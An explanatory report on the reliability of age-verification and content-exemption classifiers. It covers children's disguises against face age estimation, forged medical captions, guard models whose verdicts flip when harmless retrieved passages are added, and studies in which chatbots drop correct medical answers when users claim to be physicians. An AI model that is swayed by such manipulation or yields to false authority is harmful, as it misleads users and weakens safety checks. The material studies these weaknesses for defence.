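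### What British children report

BMG Research's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026) surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 for the UK government in late May 2026. It found that 39% had got around an age check at least once and another 14% had tried and failed. Most of these attempts involved self-declaration. Over half of all children had been asked to tick a box or give a birth date, while only 26% had ever encountered facial age estimation and 17% a request for official ID.

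Of the children who had got around a check, 63% had posed as someone else, which is 24% of all children. Among those who posed as someone old enough, 45% gave a false birth date, 11% used a parent's or relative's ID, 5% used another person's ID, and 6% used altered images or a disguise. This last group is about 1.4% of all children (6% of 24%).

Most children in the survey had never encountered a check that a disguise could fool, so the results don't show that disguises seldom work. If all the reported disguises were meant for facial checks, about 5% of the children who encountered such a check got past it with a disguise (1.4 divided by 26). The success rate is unknown because the survey doesn't show how many children tried a disguise and failed.

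Many children also avoid age checks instead of spoofing them. In the same survey, 37% had picked a website, app or game because it had no age check, and 34% had picked one because its check was easy to get around. A stricter check on one platform will presumably send some children to another. The survey answers are all self-reported, and parents usually answered the first questions before handing over the device, which may have made some children less frank.

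In May 2026, Internet Matters, a British online-safety organization, published a similar survey in which 32% of children reported getting around a check. *Response to Internet Matters report* reviews the figures for the Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA), whose members sell the checks. The most common method was giving a false birth date, which 13% of children reported, close to the 11% implied by the BMG figures. Nine percent had used someone else's login, 8% someone else's device, and 7% a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country.

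The two surveys differ more about parents. In the Internet Matters survey, 17% of parents had actively helped their child past a check. In the BMG survey, only 4% of children said that a parent had done so. Differences in question wording and in who was asked may explain some of this gap.

Internet Matters also ran focus groups, where families described children drawing on facial hair or showing the camera a video-game character. AVPA confirmed with Internet Matters that the drawn facial hair came up only in these groups, so the accounts are evidence that it has happened but not of how often. AVPA adds that such tricks should not defeat credible liveness detection, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. This addresses the video-game character better than the facial hair, because a child with a drawn-on moustache is still a live person, and the age estimator has to cope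 with the drawing itself.

### Australia, where many checks never happened

On 10 December 2025, Australia began requiring large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, is running a two-year study of the results. Its report *Early days Early Insights* (2026) describes the situation three months in but does not assess whether platforms had complied with the law.

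After Australia's teen social media ban, the share of children with accounts fell from 52% to 42%, according to a survey of more than 4,000 children and families reported in The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026). But more than eight in ten were still using social media, and daily use fell only from 60% to 58%. Children can watch without logging in or share someone else's account. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice*, reports a study that found a similar result six months into the ban, with 85% of those aged 12 to 15 still using social media.

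About half of the children who kept an account told eSafety that no platform had yet checked their age, which was the most common reason given. A better classifier would not affect these children. Others had accounts that already listed them as 16 or over, or had passed a check that overestimated their age. Deliberate tricks were less common. According to the evaluation figures in Biometric Update's *No age checks for half of Australian kids*, 12% had tried to spoof a check with methods such as make-up or someone else's ID, 10.9% had help from parents, and 7.4% used a VPN.

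AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) describes a survey by the market research company Pureprofile in which only 31% of children had ever faced a face scan, and close to half of those said they could pass as over 16. This is a commercial survey of what children say, so it doesn't measure an error rate. Still, the result is plausible for fifteen-year-olds, who may need no disguise because their faces differ little from those of sixteen-year-olds.

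### Stubble, lipstick and moustaches

*Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tests how simple disguises affect AI estimates of children's ages. The researchers used software to draw beard stubble, a moustache, eye make-up or lipstick on each face in photographs of children from three public collections. The drawings were deliberately crude, to resemble what a child could do with a marker or a parent's cosmetics. Seven models then estimated each child's age with and without the drawing. Three were specialized image networks, two were picture-text matching models retrained to judge age, and two were general-purpose models that answer questions about pictures. An estimate of 13 or more counted as passing.

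The main measure is the flip rate, the share of children whom a model correctly judged underage before the drawing and wrongly accepted after it. The table gives averages across models and collections, the worst single result, and the average when an image generator painted the same features realistically:

| Feature | Average flip rate | Worst result | Average with realistic version |
|---|---|---|---|
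| Beard stubble | 20.8% | 61.4% (MiVOLO) | 36.3% |
| Lipstick | 9.9% | 39.5% (SigLIP2) | 8.8% |
| Eye make-up | 4.8% | 22.4% (MiVOLO) | 9.8% |
| Moustache | 2.5% | 8.4% (ViT-Age) | 15.7% |

The crude moustache, the trick in the newspaper stories, was the least effective of the four disguises. A realistic moustache worked six times as often, so the low figure reflects the poor drawing more than the use of a moustache. In one example, adding stubble to a six-year-old's face led four of the seven models to place the child over the age threshold, and adding red lipstick led five to do so.

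The models probably use stubble as a shortcut for judging age, since facial hair goes with adulthood in the training pictures. The drawn stubble raised the estimated age by 2.9 years on average, compared with 0.1 years for the moustache. The moustache made some children look younger to the models. They recognized 87.9% of the children as underage both with and without it, because it caused about as many wrong verdicts as it corrected. The flip rate shows what a motivated child could achieve better than this overall rate does, since a child who already passes has no reason to draw anything.

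Flip rates under stubble depended heavily on the model. Across the collections, they ranged from 0.2% to 7.3% for LLaVA-1.6, a general-purpose model, and from 42.5% to 61.4% for MiVOLO. MiVOLO is built to use the body as well as the face, but here it had only faces. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that LLaVA's training data or design may explain its resistance, but they tested neither explanation.

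The drawings also affected some groups more than others. In the one collection broken down by race and gender, stubble flipped 24.0% of verdicts on Indian children and 23.7% on Black children, compared with 17.7% on White children and 13.9% on East Asian children. Eye make-up flipped 4.8% of verdicts on girls and 2.4% on boys, while stubble flipped similar shares for girls (19.2%) and boys (17.9%).

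### Retraining on drawn faces

Sarridis and colleagues then tried to repair the models by training only a small new classifier on the features each network produced, leaving the network's image processing unchanged. They trained it on ordinary photographs plus some altered pictures of children with drawings. In the hardest version, the altered pictures made up only 1% of the underage examples.

With ordinary training, MiVOLO recognized 59.2% of children as underage under the most damaging drawing. A method called BPA raised this to 93.0%. BPA groups the training pictures into clusters with similar features and adjusts the weight of each cluster, so that a small, difficult group, such as children with stubble, counts for more. It does not require labels for which pictures have drawings. With BPA, the flip rate under stubble ranged from 0.7% to 5.8% across all seven models.

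BPA was the best method for every model when altered pictures were this scarce. With more of them, ordinary training caught up somewhat, reaching 81.4% for MiVOLO when altered pictures made up 10% of the underage examples. GroupDRO, an alternative, helped some models but left MiVOLO at 70.7% in that setting, worse than ordinary training.

The test after retraining used only children, so a classifier that labelled everyone underage would score 100% on it, and Sarridis and colleagues give no error rate for adults. The retrained models may have learned to ignore stubble, or they may simply have become more likely to classify people as children. The test drawings were also the same four used in training, and a child might still pass as an adult with a fake beard or a wig.

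Another limit, which the researchers acknowledge, is that all the disguises were simulated. Stubble drawn on a face with a real marker smudges, catches the light and moves with the face, so it may work better or worse than the simulation. The models also judged single pictures, whereas a platform can combine a face with account activity. The flip rates are therefore good evidence that the models rely on cues that are easy to fake, but they don't predict how many children would get past a commercial product.

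### Demanding an apparent age of 25

Shops in Britain often ask anyone who looks under 25 to prove that they are at least 18. Online services can use the same buffer, which NIST calls Challenge-25. To reduce the chance of admitting a minor, the software admits only people whose estimated age is at least 25 and asks the rest for further proof of age, such as a document.

Hanaoka and colleagues measured the effect on photographs from US immigration offices. In the August 2025 update, which covers 33 algorithms, the share of people whom the rule admitted depended heavily on their true age and on the software. Three examples show the range:

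| Algorithm | Age 14 | Age 16 | Age 17 | Age 18 | Age 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia, newer version | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| Yoti, newest version | 1.0% | 3.9% | 6.7% | 8.7% | 24.2% |
| Hzailu | 24.6% | 44.4% | 52.2% | 59.0% | 71.7% |

The best software wrongly admits very few children, but it also flags many young adults who are old enough. The Idemia algorithm sends 97% of eighteen-year-olds and 90% of twenty-year-olds to a second check. By 15 May 2026, the lowest false positive rate under the rule was 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point, for a Dermalog algorithm, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. If that figure is for seventeen-year-olds, it is a slight improvement on the previous summer's 1.9%.

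A larger buffer soon brings diminishing returns. Hanaoka and colleagues average the error rates separately for minors, giving the younger ones less weight, and for adults aged 18 to 71. With the Idemia algorithm, requiring an apparent age of 22 admits 1.5% of minors and delays 8.5% of adults. Suppose 1,000 minors and 10,000 adults try to enter. Raising the threshold from 22 to 25 stops 12 more minors and delays 550 more adults, or about 46 adults per minor. Raising it from 25 to 28 stops 2 more minors and delays another 540 adults, or 270 per minor. The last figure is rough because error rates that small are hard to measure precisely. Whether keeping out one minor justifies delaying 46 adults depends on what the site contains and on how many of the delayed adults have a document to show.

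The burden of age checks and the protection they offer also vary by group, so a buffer that looks generous on average can give a particular group little protection. With one Innovatrics algorithm, 17% of seventeen-year-old girls born in East Africa passed as 25 or older, compared with 1.4% of girls born in East Asia and none of the boys born in Eastern Europe.

Children can also try more than once. NIST's test uses stored photographs and leaves out sessions in which someone presents their face repeatedly. But its staff also ran the algorithms on self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina took daily for years, and even the steadiest algorithm's estimates varied by about two years from what his age alone would predict. In a one-minute video of a NIST researcher, the estimates shifted as he talked, smiled and frowned, and tended to be higher when he wore thick-rimmed glasses. If a seventeen-year-old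 has a 2% chance of passing on each attempt, ten independent attempts give an 18% chance of passing at least once. Attempts with the same face aren't independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but AVPA has good reason to recommend a limit on retries.

NIST excludes disguises and cosmetics, and Sarridis and colleagues used no buffer, so neither shows how well a buffer withstands a disguise, but their figures can be compared. The seven-year gap between 18 and 25 is larger than the average effect of any drawing on most of the models. The exceptions were MiVOLO, whose age estimates rose by as much as 8.6 years with stubble, and SigLIP2, whose estimates rose by 8.6 years with lipstick in one collection. A seven-year buffer should therefore stop many crude disguises, though some children's estimated ages will rise by more than the average.

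An age buffer is much harder to apply when the age limit is 13. Requiring an apparent age of 20 would send almost every teenager to a second check, and a fourteen-year-old has no driving licence and may have no passport. Platforms with low limits need either a smaller buffer, which increases the risk from disguises, or another kind of evidence.

### The objection to documents

British children rate official ID as the most effective age check. In the BMG Research survey, 86% of those who had encountered it thought it worked, compared with 73% for facial estimation. It also requires the most personal information. Someone who wants to read about sexual health or visit a legal pornography site has to give a company their name and birth date, and perhaps a picture of their face, and trust that company not to keep a record of the visit.

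Services that collect identity documents to check age can fail to keep them safe. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that a breach at a customer-service contractor might have exposed ID photographs of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to appeal a decision about their age. Facial estimation can avoid such exposure if the service deletes the picture, but a buffer above the age limit weakens this advantage because it sends nearly all young adults on to a document check.

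In the BMG survey, 86% of children said it mattered to them that their online activity was private. Of those who had completed an age check, 71% trusted that their information was secure, though only 22% trusted it strongly.

A partial remedy is to have a separate identity service check a user's passport once and then tell websites only that the user is over 18. A well-designed system can also keep the service from learning which websites the user visits. This approach doesn't help adults who have no documents, and a parent can still pass the check on a child's device.

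### Chatbots and the rule for doubt

A conversation with an AI chatbot provides more evidence of age than a tick box, and some companies now use that evidence. In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT. A model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the stated age, how long the account has existed, when the user is active and how use changes over time. If the model predicts that the user is a minor, or the result is uncertain, ChatGPT applies its under-18 settings, which restrict content such as sexual role play and graphic violence. Adults given those settings can restore full access by proving their age with a selfie or an ID.

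When the system is unsure of a user's age, it applies the protections for minors, much as the law of war presumes that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian. This default suits a chatbot, as an age buffer suits an adult website, because an adult wrongly treated as a minor is inconvenienced but can correct the error. The drawback is that the system treats every user's habits as evidence of age, including those of teachers who ask for help with homework.

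A chatbot can restrict users of uncertain age by treating them as minors, but the same default would be dangerous in a chat room for teenagers. An adult treated as a minor there would gain access to real minors, so anyone could get in by keeping their age uncertain. The platform has to withhold contact when a user's age is in doubt, for example by switching off chat until the user passes a check.

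### Adults who pass as children

The known cases of this deception are serious, and many involved no technical skill. In February 2021 a British court jailed David Wilson, then 36, for 25 years for sexual offences against boys. He had posed as teenage girls on Facebook, and the National Crime Agency said that he had approached more than 5,000 boys. He used false profiles to seem young, and asking users to declare their own age does nothing to test such profiles. Facebook helped to expose him through the behaviour around an account rather than its profile. It noticed that a number of boys had sent indecent images to an account that supposedly belonged to a girl of 13.

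A face check would stop a 36-year-old man from passing as 13 using his own face, but it is much less useful against younger adults. For people aged 18 to 24, the better algorithms in NIST's test are wrong by two to three years on average, so they can easily estimate a 19-year-old's age as 16 even when that person isn't trying to deceive anyone. A buffer could help here too if it were set below the age limit instead of above it. A room for people under 18 might admit only those who look 14 or younger, but it would then turn away most of the older teenagers it is meant to serve.

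Forgers can also skip the face check by using an account that has already passed it. Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, began requiring a facial age check for chat worldwide in January 2026, and uses the result to limit users to chatting with people of about their own age. Within days, Wired reported that sellers on eBay were offering accounts already verified as belonging to children, some as young as nine, for a few dollars. The verification on such an account is genuine, but it was for someone other than the current user. Repeating the check at unpredictable times would catch some buyers, as would watching for sudden changes in how an account is used.

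Stricter tests for adults posing as children risk rejecting real children. This risk is clearest offline, in Britain's dispute over using facial age estimation in immigration cases, where an adult may gain by claiming to be a child. Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies* reports an objection from the Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium that trauma can change a person's appearance. A child who looks older because of hardship could then fail the test and lose protection meant for children.

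## Medical, educational and professional exemptions online

A platform's exemption for medical or educational material depends on the material's purpose, whereas an age check depends on whether a person belongs to a protected group. Instagram allows a photograph of a bare breast if it teaches people to look for cancer, but not if someone posted it to arouse. The image can be identical in both cases, so a classifier has to infer the purpose from the caption, the setting and the account, most of which the person posting controls.

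### A ban with exceptions

Platforms usually write such a rule as a ban followed by a list of contexts that lift it. Meta's *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* standard bans "Visible female nipples, except in a breastfeeding, or act of protest context". It also allows them with a warning label "when shared in a medical or health context". Its general principle is "Where appropriate and such intent is clear, we make allowances for the content." Meta removes other sexual imagery by default, to keep out pictures of minors and of people who did not consent. The law of war resolves doubt in favour of protection, but a mistaken exemption online can harm the person in the picture.

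A medical context does not always have the same effect under Meta's standard:

| What a post in a medical context shows | What Meta does |
|---|---|
| Female nipples, for example after a mastectomy | Adds a warning label |
| Genitals during birth or a self-examination for cancer | Adds a warning label |
| Nudity in the context of gender confirmation surgery | Adds a label and limits it to adults |
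| Realistic images of explicit sexual activity | Removes it |

The intermediate options reduce the harm from mistakes. For example, pornography wrongly exempted as medical does less harm if only adults can see it than if everyone can.

YouTube has a similar exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic content. Reviewers first decide whether a video breaks a rule, then whether it contains enough context to justify an exception. Surgical footage showing open wounds is more likely to stay up if the video explains what the surgery is for, and less likely if the title presents it as shocking. Some material may not qualify even with context, including hardcore pornography and instructions for building a bomb. YouTube expanded on these criteria in December 2025 across its rules on nudity, self-harm, hate speech and other subjects (Naidu, 2025, *YouTube details out criteria for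 educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions*).

### What a caption is worth

The two surgery videos in YouTube's example could contain identical footage. A pornographer can type a caption as easily as a hospital can, so requiring one doesn't make forgery harder than honest use. A clinical setting is slightly harder to fake, but any film-maker can afford a white coat and an examination couch.

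YouTube's main safeguard is a rule about where the context appears. It may disregard explanations in comments, tags or channel descriptions, and for the riskiest subjects, such as self-harm and graphic violence, it requires the explanation in the video or audio itself, so that viewers still get the context when another website embeds the video. This also makes the context harder to strip, because a hostile reposter can drop a written description more easily than a narrator's voice. It does much less to prevent forgery, since anyone can record a sentence of narration.

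In *For Educational Purposes Only*, Australia's Online Hate Prevention Institute reports that neo-Nazis have used the educational exception as cover to post material that glorifies Hitler. The institute still wants platforms to allow teaching about the Nazis.

A filter that ignores context can't be fooled by a false caption, but it removes every post the exemption was meant to protect. Suppose 1,000 posts show bare breasts and 50 of them are about cancer. A filter that looks only for nudity removes all 1,000, including the 50 about cancer. If the filter instead spares any post that mentions cancer, it keeps those 50, but it also keeps any of the other 950 whose owners add the word.

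### Breast cancer posts on Instagram

*Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions by Meta (then called Facebook), concerns a pink image that a user in Brazil posted in October 2020 for a breast cancer awareness campaign. The image contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of them with uncovered nipples. A classifier trained to find nudity removed the post without human involvement. The company's rules expressly allowed such pictures, but its software failed to recognize the words "Breast Cancer", written in Portuguese at the top of the image. The user had added no comment, so only the image itself showed the post's purpose.

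The user appealed, but Facebook did not restore the post until December, after the Board had taken the case and the month-long campaign was over. The company argued that the case was now moot. The Board disagreed and recommended better detection of text in images, appeals to a human reviewer, and regular audits of automated removals.

Meta deployed better text recognition in July 2021. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, the change helped send an additional 2,500 posts that the old system would have removed to human reviewers in one 30-day period in 2023. The figure doesn't show how many of those posts stayed up. This is a sensible way to use a forgeable mark, because words about cancer lead to human review instead of an automatic exemption, so a forger gains little by adding them.

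Errors continued after the fix. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) decision covers 15 posts that Meta wrongly removed in October and November 2024. Six were illustrations of symptoms, five showed mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos, and four were photographs with captions about people's experience of the disease. Many had hashtags such as #breastcancer. Meta restored all 15 after the Board asked about them.

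Fifteen appealed cases don't show how often the system errs. The Board had recommended an audit of a representative sample of automated removals, which would provide that figure, but it considers that Meta never addressed the recommendation. Meta also declined to guarantee human review of appeals over nudity, saying that reviewers already handle them except when capacity is short.

Text filters can misread medical material too. In *RELIANCE*, Balloli, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested three moderation models on questions about pregnancy, along with transcripts of TikTok videos that answered them. OpenAI's omni-moderation flagged 3.57% of these inputs, and it classed "How much kicking should a pregnant woman feel?" as violence, presumably because of the word "kicking". The other two models flagged none of the inputs, but one of them, Llama Guard 3, flagged 4.2% of chatbots' answers, mostly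 as specialized advice, which is what a pregnant woman with a medical question wants. These rates are low, but at 3.57% a platform would wrongly block about 36,000 of every million such inputs.

### Photographs for a doctor

In 2022, The New York Times reported that a father in California had photographed his toddler's inflamed groin so that a doctor could diagnose it. The doctor used the picture and prescribed antibiotics. Google's software flagged the photographs as child sexual abuse material when they reached its cloud storage. According to PhoneArena's *Man cleared by cops after taking medical photo of his kid*, the company reported him to the US clearing house for such material. That led to a police investigation, which cleared him.

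Google nonetheless kept his account closed. He lost his contacts, emails, photographs and phone plan, according to The Daily Beast's *Google Brought Cops Down on Dad Who Took Medical Pics*. Gizmodo describes a similar case in Houston, where a paediatrician had asked for the pictures. The father's phone backed them up automatically, and he lost his email address while buying a house.

The medical purpose was real in both cases, but the evidence for it was in a conversation with a doctor, not in the photographs, so a better image classifier would not have found it.

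Platforms detect abuse images in two main ways. Matching compares each upload with a database of images that reviewers have confirmed as abuse. Google's *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* credits this method with an "incredibly low" false positive rate, which is plausible because an innocent family photograph will almost never resemble a database entry closely enough to match. Matching can catch copies and near-copies but not new images, so the flag on a picture the father had just taken presumably came from the second method, a classifier that judges unfamiliar images by their content. A classifier can find abuse that nobody has reported yet, but it can also mistake a medical picture for abuse.

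Even a small error rate affects many people at this scale. In 2021 Google filed more than 600,000 reports and disabled more than 270,000 accounts, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022). An error rate of one in a thousand would mean about 270 accounts disabled by mistake. The true rate is unknown, though a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said such mistakes may be more common than the known cases suggest. Google now reviews appeals in child-safety cases up to twice, and users can add information for the second review.

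Synthetic images weaken both methods. A newly generated image has no match in a database, and it is harder to say whether the person shown is a minor. Unlike a real person, an invented figure has only an apparent age, so whoever made it can call it an adult. Age-estimation software is too imprecise to settle borderline cases. Meta largely avoids the question by applying its ban on sexual imagery to AI-generated pictures too, whatever the apparent age. A site that allows adult pornography has to decide who counts as a minor, and the safer choice is to include any figure that might look under 18.

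### From good words to guard models

Spam filters had to deal with easily faked context long before image filters did. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) tested two filters trained on almost half a million Hotmail messages. Each filter gave positive weights to words typical of spam and negative weights to words typical of legitimate mail, then blocked a message if the total weight of its words passed a threshold.

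Lowd and Meek scaled the weights so that the median blocked message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding a word with a weight of −0.01 therefore gives that message 1% of the reduction it needs to get through. A spammer with no access to the filters could get half of the blocked spam through by adding fewer than 150 well-chosen words, and one who could send test messages could do it with 30. Adding random dictionary words made messages more likely to be blocked, because spammers had used them so much that the filters treated them as a sign of spam. The more accurate filter, which missed 31% less spam in ordinary use, was also vulnerable.

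In preliminary tests, frequent retraining helped. A monotone classifier would block the attack altogether, but it would also ignore honest captions.

Harmless text can change the verdicts of current moderation models, even though these models read whole passages instead of adding up words. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied guard models, which check what users ask a chatbot and what it answers. Many chatbots look up documents and attach them to the user's question. The researchers took 6,795 harmful questions, attached five Wikipedia passages to each, and compared the guards' verdicts with and without the passages. The passages did not make the questions less harmful, so the verdicts should have stayed the same.

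On average, the verdict changed for 10.9% of the questions, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 did worst, changing its verdict on 24% of questions. In every hundred questions, it missed roughly 22 harmful ones that it had caught before and caught about 2 that it had missed. When the guards checked answers instead of questions, 8.4% of verdicts changed.

Adding one passage affected verdicts nearly as much as adding ten. Randomly chosen passages also changed verdicts, which suggests that relevance does not fully explain the effect. Telling the guard models to ignore the added text, or letting them reason for longer, helped only slightly. Nobody chose the passages to mislead the models, so an adversary who could test different texts would probably have a larger effect than these averages.

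More detailed rules help models moderate ordinary posts. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues had people label 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, then gave general-purpose models different amounts of the platform's policy. With only the names and short descriptions of the banned categories, the models flagged far more posts than the human reviewers. Adding detailed rules, including the exceptions, roughly halved the number of flags and made the verdicts more accurate.

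In a random sample of 1,000 posts, human reviewers judged 27 to be unsafe. Google's Gemini 3.5, given the full policy, caught 18 of these and wrongly flagged about 15 harmless posts. Bluesky's own system caught only 12% of the unsafe posts but flagged no harmless ones. At its rate in the sample, Gemini would have wrongly flagged about 17 million of the 1.14 billion Bluesky posts the researchers collected from ten months of 2025, though this estimate is rough because it is based on about 15 posts.

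The exceptions were also a source of disagreement between two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, which often differed over whether a post was rude or acceptable. Both were given the same policy, but when they disagreed, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen more often cited the exceptions. The benchmark does not include posts with deliberately false context, so the models' good results do not show that they can distinguish an honest caption from a forged one.

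### Saying "as a physician"

Users can claim an exemption for themselves as well as for their posts. For example, a user can claim professional status by telling a chatbot "I'm a doctor", which is as easy to type when it is false as when it is true.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five openly available models 50 harmless medical questions, either with no introduction or after the user claimed to be a patient, a physician or a pharmacology researcher. Answers averaged 188 words for an anonymous user, 259 for a claimed patient and 268 for a claimed physician. Stating an identity lengthened the answers, but claiming to be a professional had no clear advantage over claiming to be a patient.

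The researchers also asked 50 safety questions, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia, and recorded whether each answer included a warning. Warnings appeared in 90.8% of answers to anonymous users, 94.4% of answers to users who claimed to be physicians and 89.6% of answers to users who claimed to be researchers. Neither claim clearly changed the rate, contrary to the study's prediction that experts would get fewer warnings. This is reassuring, but a model should answer these questions for anyone, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model would refuse an anonymous user.

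Stating a role, such as teacher, can make a model more cautious, so a user who does this to get a franker answer may get more warnings. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) asked six models about books that some authorities had restricted and books that they had not. The models almost never refused to answer. The difference in warnings between the two groups was largest when the prompt mentioned a parent, teacher or librarian because, according to the paper, these roles suggest a decision about a vulnerable reader.

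Claims of expertise had a clearer effect on whether models stood by correct answers. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran 1.2 million trials with five models and 500 medical questions. In half of the set-ups, the model first answered the question, and the user then contradicted it with a false claim. The researchers counted how often a model abandoned a correct answer:

| Who the user claimed to be | Correct answers abandoned |
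|---|---|
| Layperson | 5.1% |
| Nurse | 5.8% |
| Medical student | 8.2% |
| Physician | 9.0% |

After adjusting for differences between questions and models, the odds that a model gave in were 2.62 times as high for a physician as for a layperson. One version of DeepSeek gave in to physicians 20.8% of the time, while GPT-OSS-120B did so only 0.5% of the time.

Models gave in to the follow-up challenge less often when the user invented evidence: 5.7% of the time when the user cited several fabricated sources, compared with 8.7% when the user cited nothing. Their written reasoning focused more on evidence that arrived after they had answered, and a bare claim of authority gave them less to check.

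A model is also less likely to correct a real physician who misremembers a dose than a layperson with the same false belief. Verifying the physician's licence would not fix this, because a licensed physician can still be wrong.

### Checking the licence

Some services now check users' professions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* is free for verified clinicians in the United States. To join, a user needs a National Provider Identifier, the number that identifies American health professionals, and a licence that an outside company can verify. The government publishes these identifiers, so supplying one is little evidence that a user is a clinician. Verification therefore depends mostly on the licence check, which is stronger evidence if the company confirms that the licence belongs to the person signing up.

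According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool*, the product supports tasks such as documentation and medical research. The same kind of clinician verification could also control access to answers that a chatbot withholds from the public. However, a colleague or relative might use a verified account, as buyers of age-checked Roblox accounts did, and preventing this requires repeated identity checks. A genuine clinician might also seek answers for a harmful purpose, so the chatbot would still need to consider what the user asks for.

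Verification also excludes people with good reasons to ask. OpenAI's programme accepts physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States. For now it excludes registered nurses and clinicians in other countries, although the company plans to extend it to more groups and countries.

In an invented example, 1,000 requests begin with "as a physician" and 400 of them come from real physicians. A chatbot that accepts every claim answers 600 impostors. If it answers only verified accounts, and 300 of the physicians and 6 of the impostors have one, it answers 6 impostors and turns away 100 physicians. Verification then does less harm unless turning away a physician is at least about six times as bad as answering an impostor.

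Answering most medical questions for an impostor does almost no harm, because the answers are in any textbook. A chatbot can therefore accept a user's claim to work in medicine and use more technical language. But an unverified claim should not be enough to get the few answers that could help someone cause serious injury.

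## Measuring the robustness of an exemption classifier

Overall accuracy, the share of cases a classifier gets right, is a poor measure of how well it resists forgery. Suppose a test collection holds 1,000 medical and 9,000 military vehicles, and 20 of the military ones carry a forged red cross. A classifier that mistakes all 20 for medical vehicles loses only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy and might still score 97%. In use, the enemy decides how many vehicles carry the forgery. If all 9,000 do, and the classifier mistakes them all for medical vehicles, its accuracy can't exceed 10%.

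Software can also improve on average without getting harder to fool. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* describes results for morphs, photos that blend two people's faces so that both people match. Over seven years, leading developers greatly reduced how often their software failed to recognize people, but they made little or no progress in reducing its vulnerability to morphs.

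### A scorecard

A useful scorecard reports false denials and false grants separately, both on ordinary inputs and under attack, along with the resources the attacks required. The table below gives an example with invented figures for a working vehicle classifier and two useless systems. It counts only errors that remain after any human review.

| Measure | Working classifier | Spares everything | Spares nothing |
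|---|---|---|---|
| False denials, ordinary inputs | 4% | 0% | 100% |
| False denials under stripping | 15% | 0% | 100% |
| False grants, ordinary inputs | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| False grants under forgery | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| Flip rate under stripping | 11% | 0% | No correct cases to flip |
| Flip rate under forgery | 26% | No correct cases to flip | 0% |
| False denials in the worst-served group | 22% (unmarked ambulances) | 0% | 100% |
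| Cheapest forgery that works | Two days, $300 and a similar model | Any vehicle passes | None exists |
| Cases referred to a person | 6%, or 25% under attack | 0% | 0% |

Each flip rate is calculated from the rows above it. Of every 100 military vehicles, the working classifier labels 95 correctly before the forgery and 70 after it, so the forgery flips 25 of the 95, or 26%.

A system that spares everything looks perfectly robust if its developer tests only stripping, as does one that spares nothing if its developer tests only forgery. Some real detectors come close to the first case, labelling almost everything genuine. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) tested twenty programs for distinguishing genuine photographs from AI-generated ones, using 1,000 of each. Seven accepted at least 96.2% of the genuine photographs but caught at most 5.5% of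 the generated ones. Their accuracy is therefore about 50% on a balanced collection, but it would be more than 95% on a collection with 99 genuine photographs for every generated one.

Averaging results across attacks hides weaknesses. *Auto-ART* describes a comparison of 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. The models' worst-case results were below random guessing, even where their averages had improved. An opponent will use the attack that works best, so the scorecard should report a separate flip rate for each manipulation.

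The row for the worst-served group should give counts as well as percentages, because 22% may mean 2 vehicles out of 9. The cost row should list the first working forgery separately from copies of it. Finding a paint pattern that fools a classifier might take a laboratory several months, but anyone with the design can copy it for the price of the paint.

The last row shows whether a system makes few mistakes only because it refers every difficult case to a person.

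### Tests with fake faces

Face recognition has well-developed standards for tests of this kind. They define a presentation attack as an attempt to interfere with a system by showing its camera something misleading, such as a printed photograph, a video on a tablet or a silicone mask. Two error rates describe the software that detects such attacks:

- The **attack presentation classification error rate** (APCER) is the share of fake presentations that the software accepts as genuine.
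- The **bona fide presentation classification error rate** (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that the software rejects as fake.

When an age check exempts children, an adult who fools it by wearing a mask to pass as a child causes a false grant, and a child who uses a mask to pass as an adult causes a false denial.

Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers for NIST, using about 20,000 fake presentations of nine types and 21,000 genuine ones. They distinguished impersonation, in which the attacker poses as a particular person, from evasion, in which the attacker only wants to avoid recognition. A child's disguise is closer to evasion. The table gives the lowest share of fakes that any algorithm missed when it rejected 1% of genuine pictures:

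| Type of fake | Missed, impersonation test | Missed, evasion test |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph or screen, with edges and hands in view | 0% | 0.9% |
| The same, zoomed in | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |

Error rates rose for every algorithm when zooming in hid the edges of the photograph or tablet and the hands holding it. The algorithms had probably used the edges and hands as a shortcut, which an attacker can remove by moving closer to the camera.

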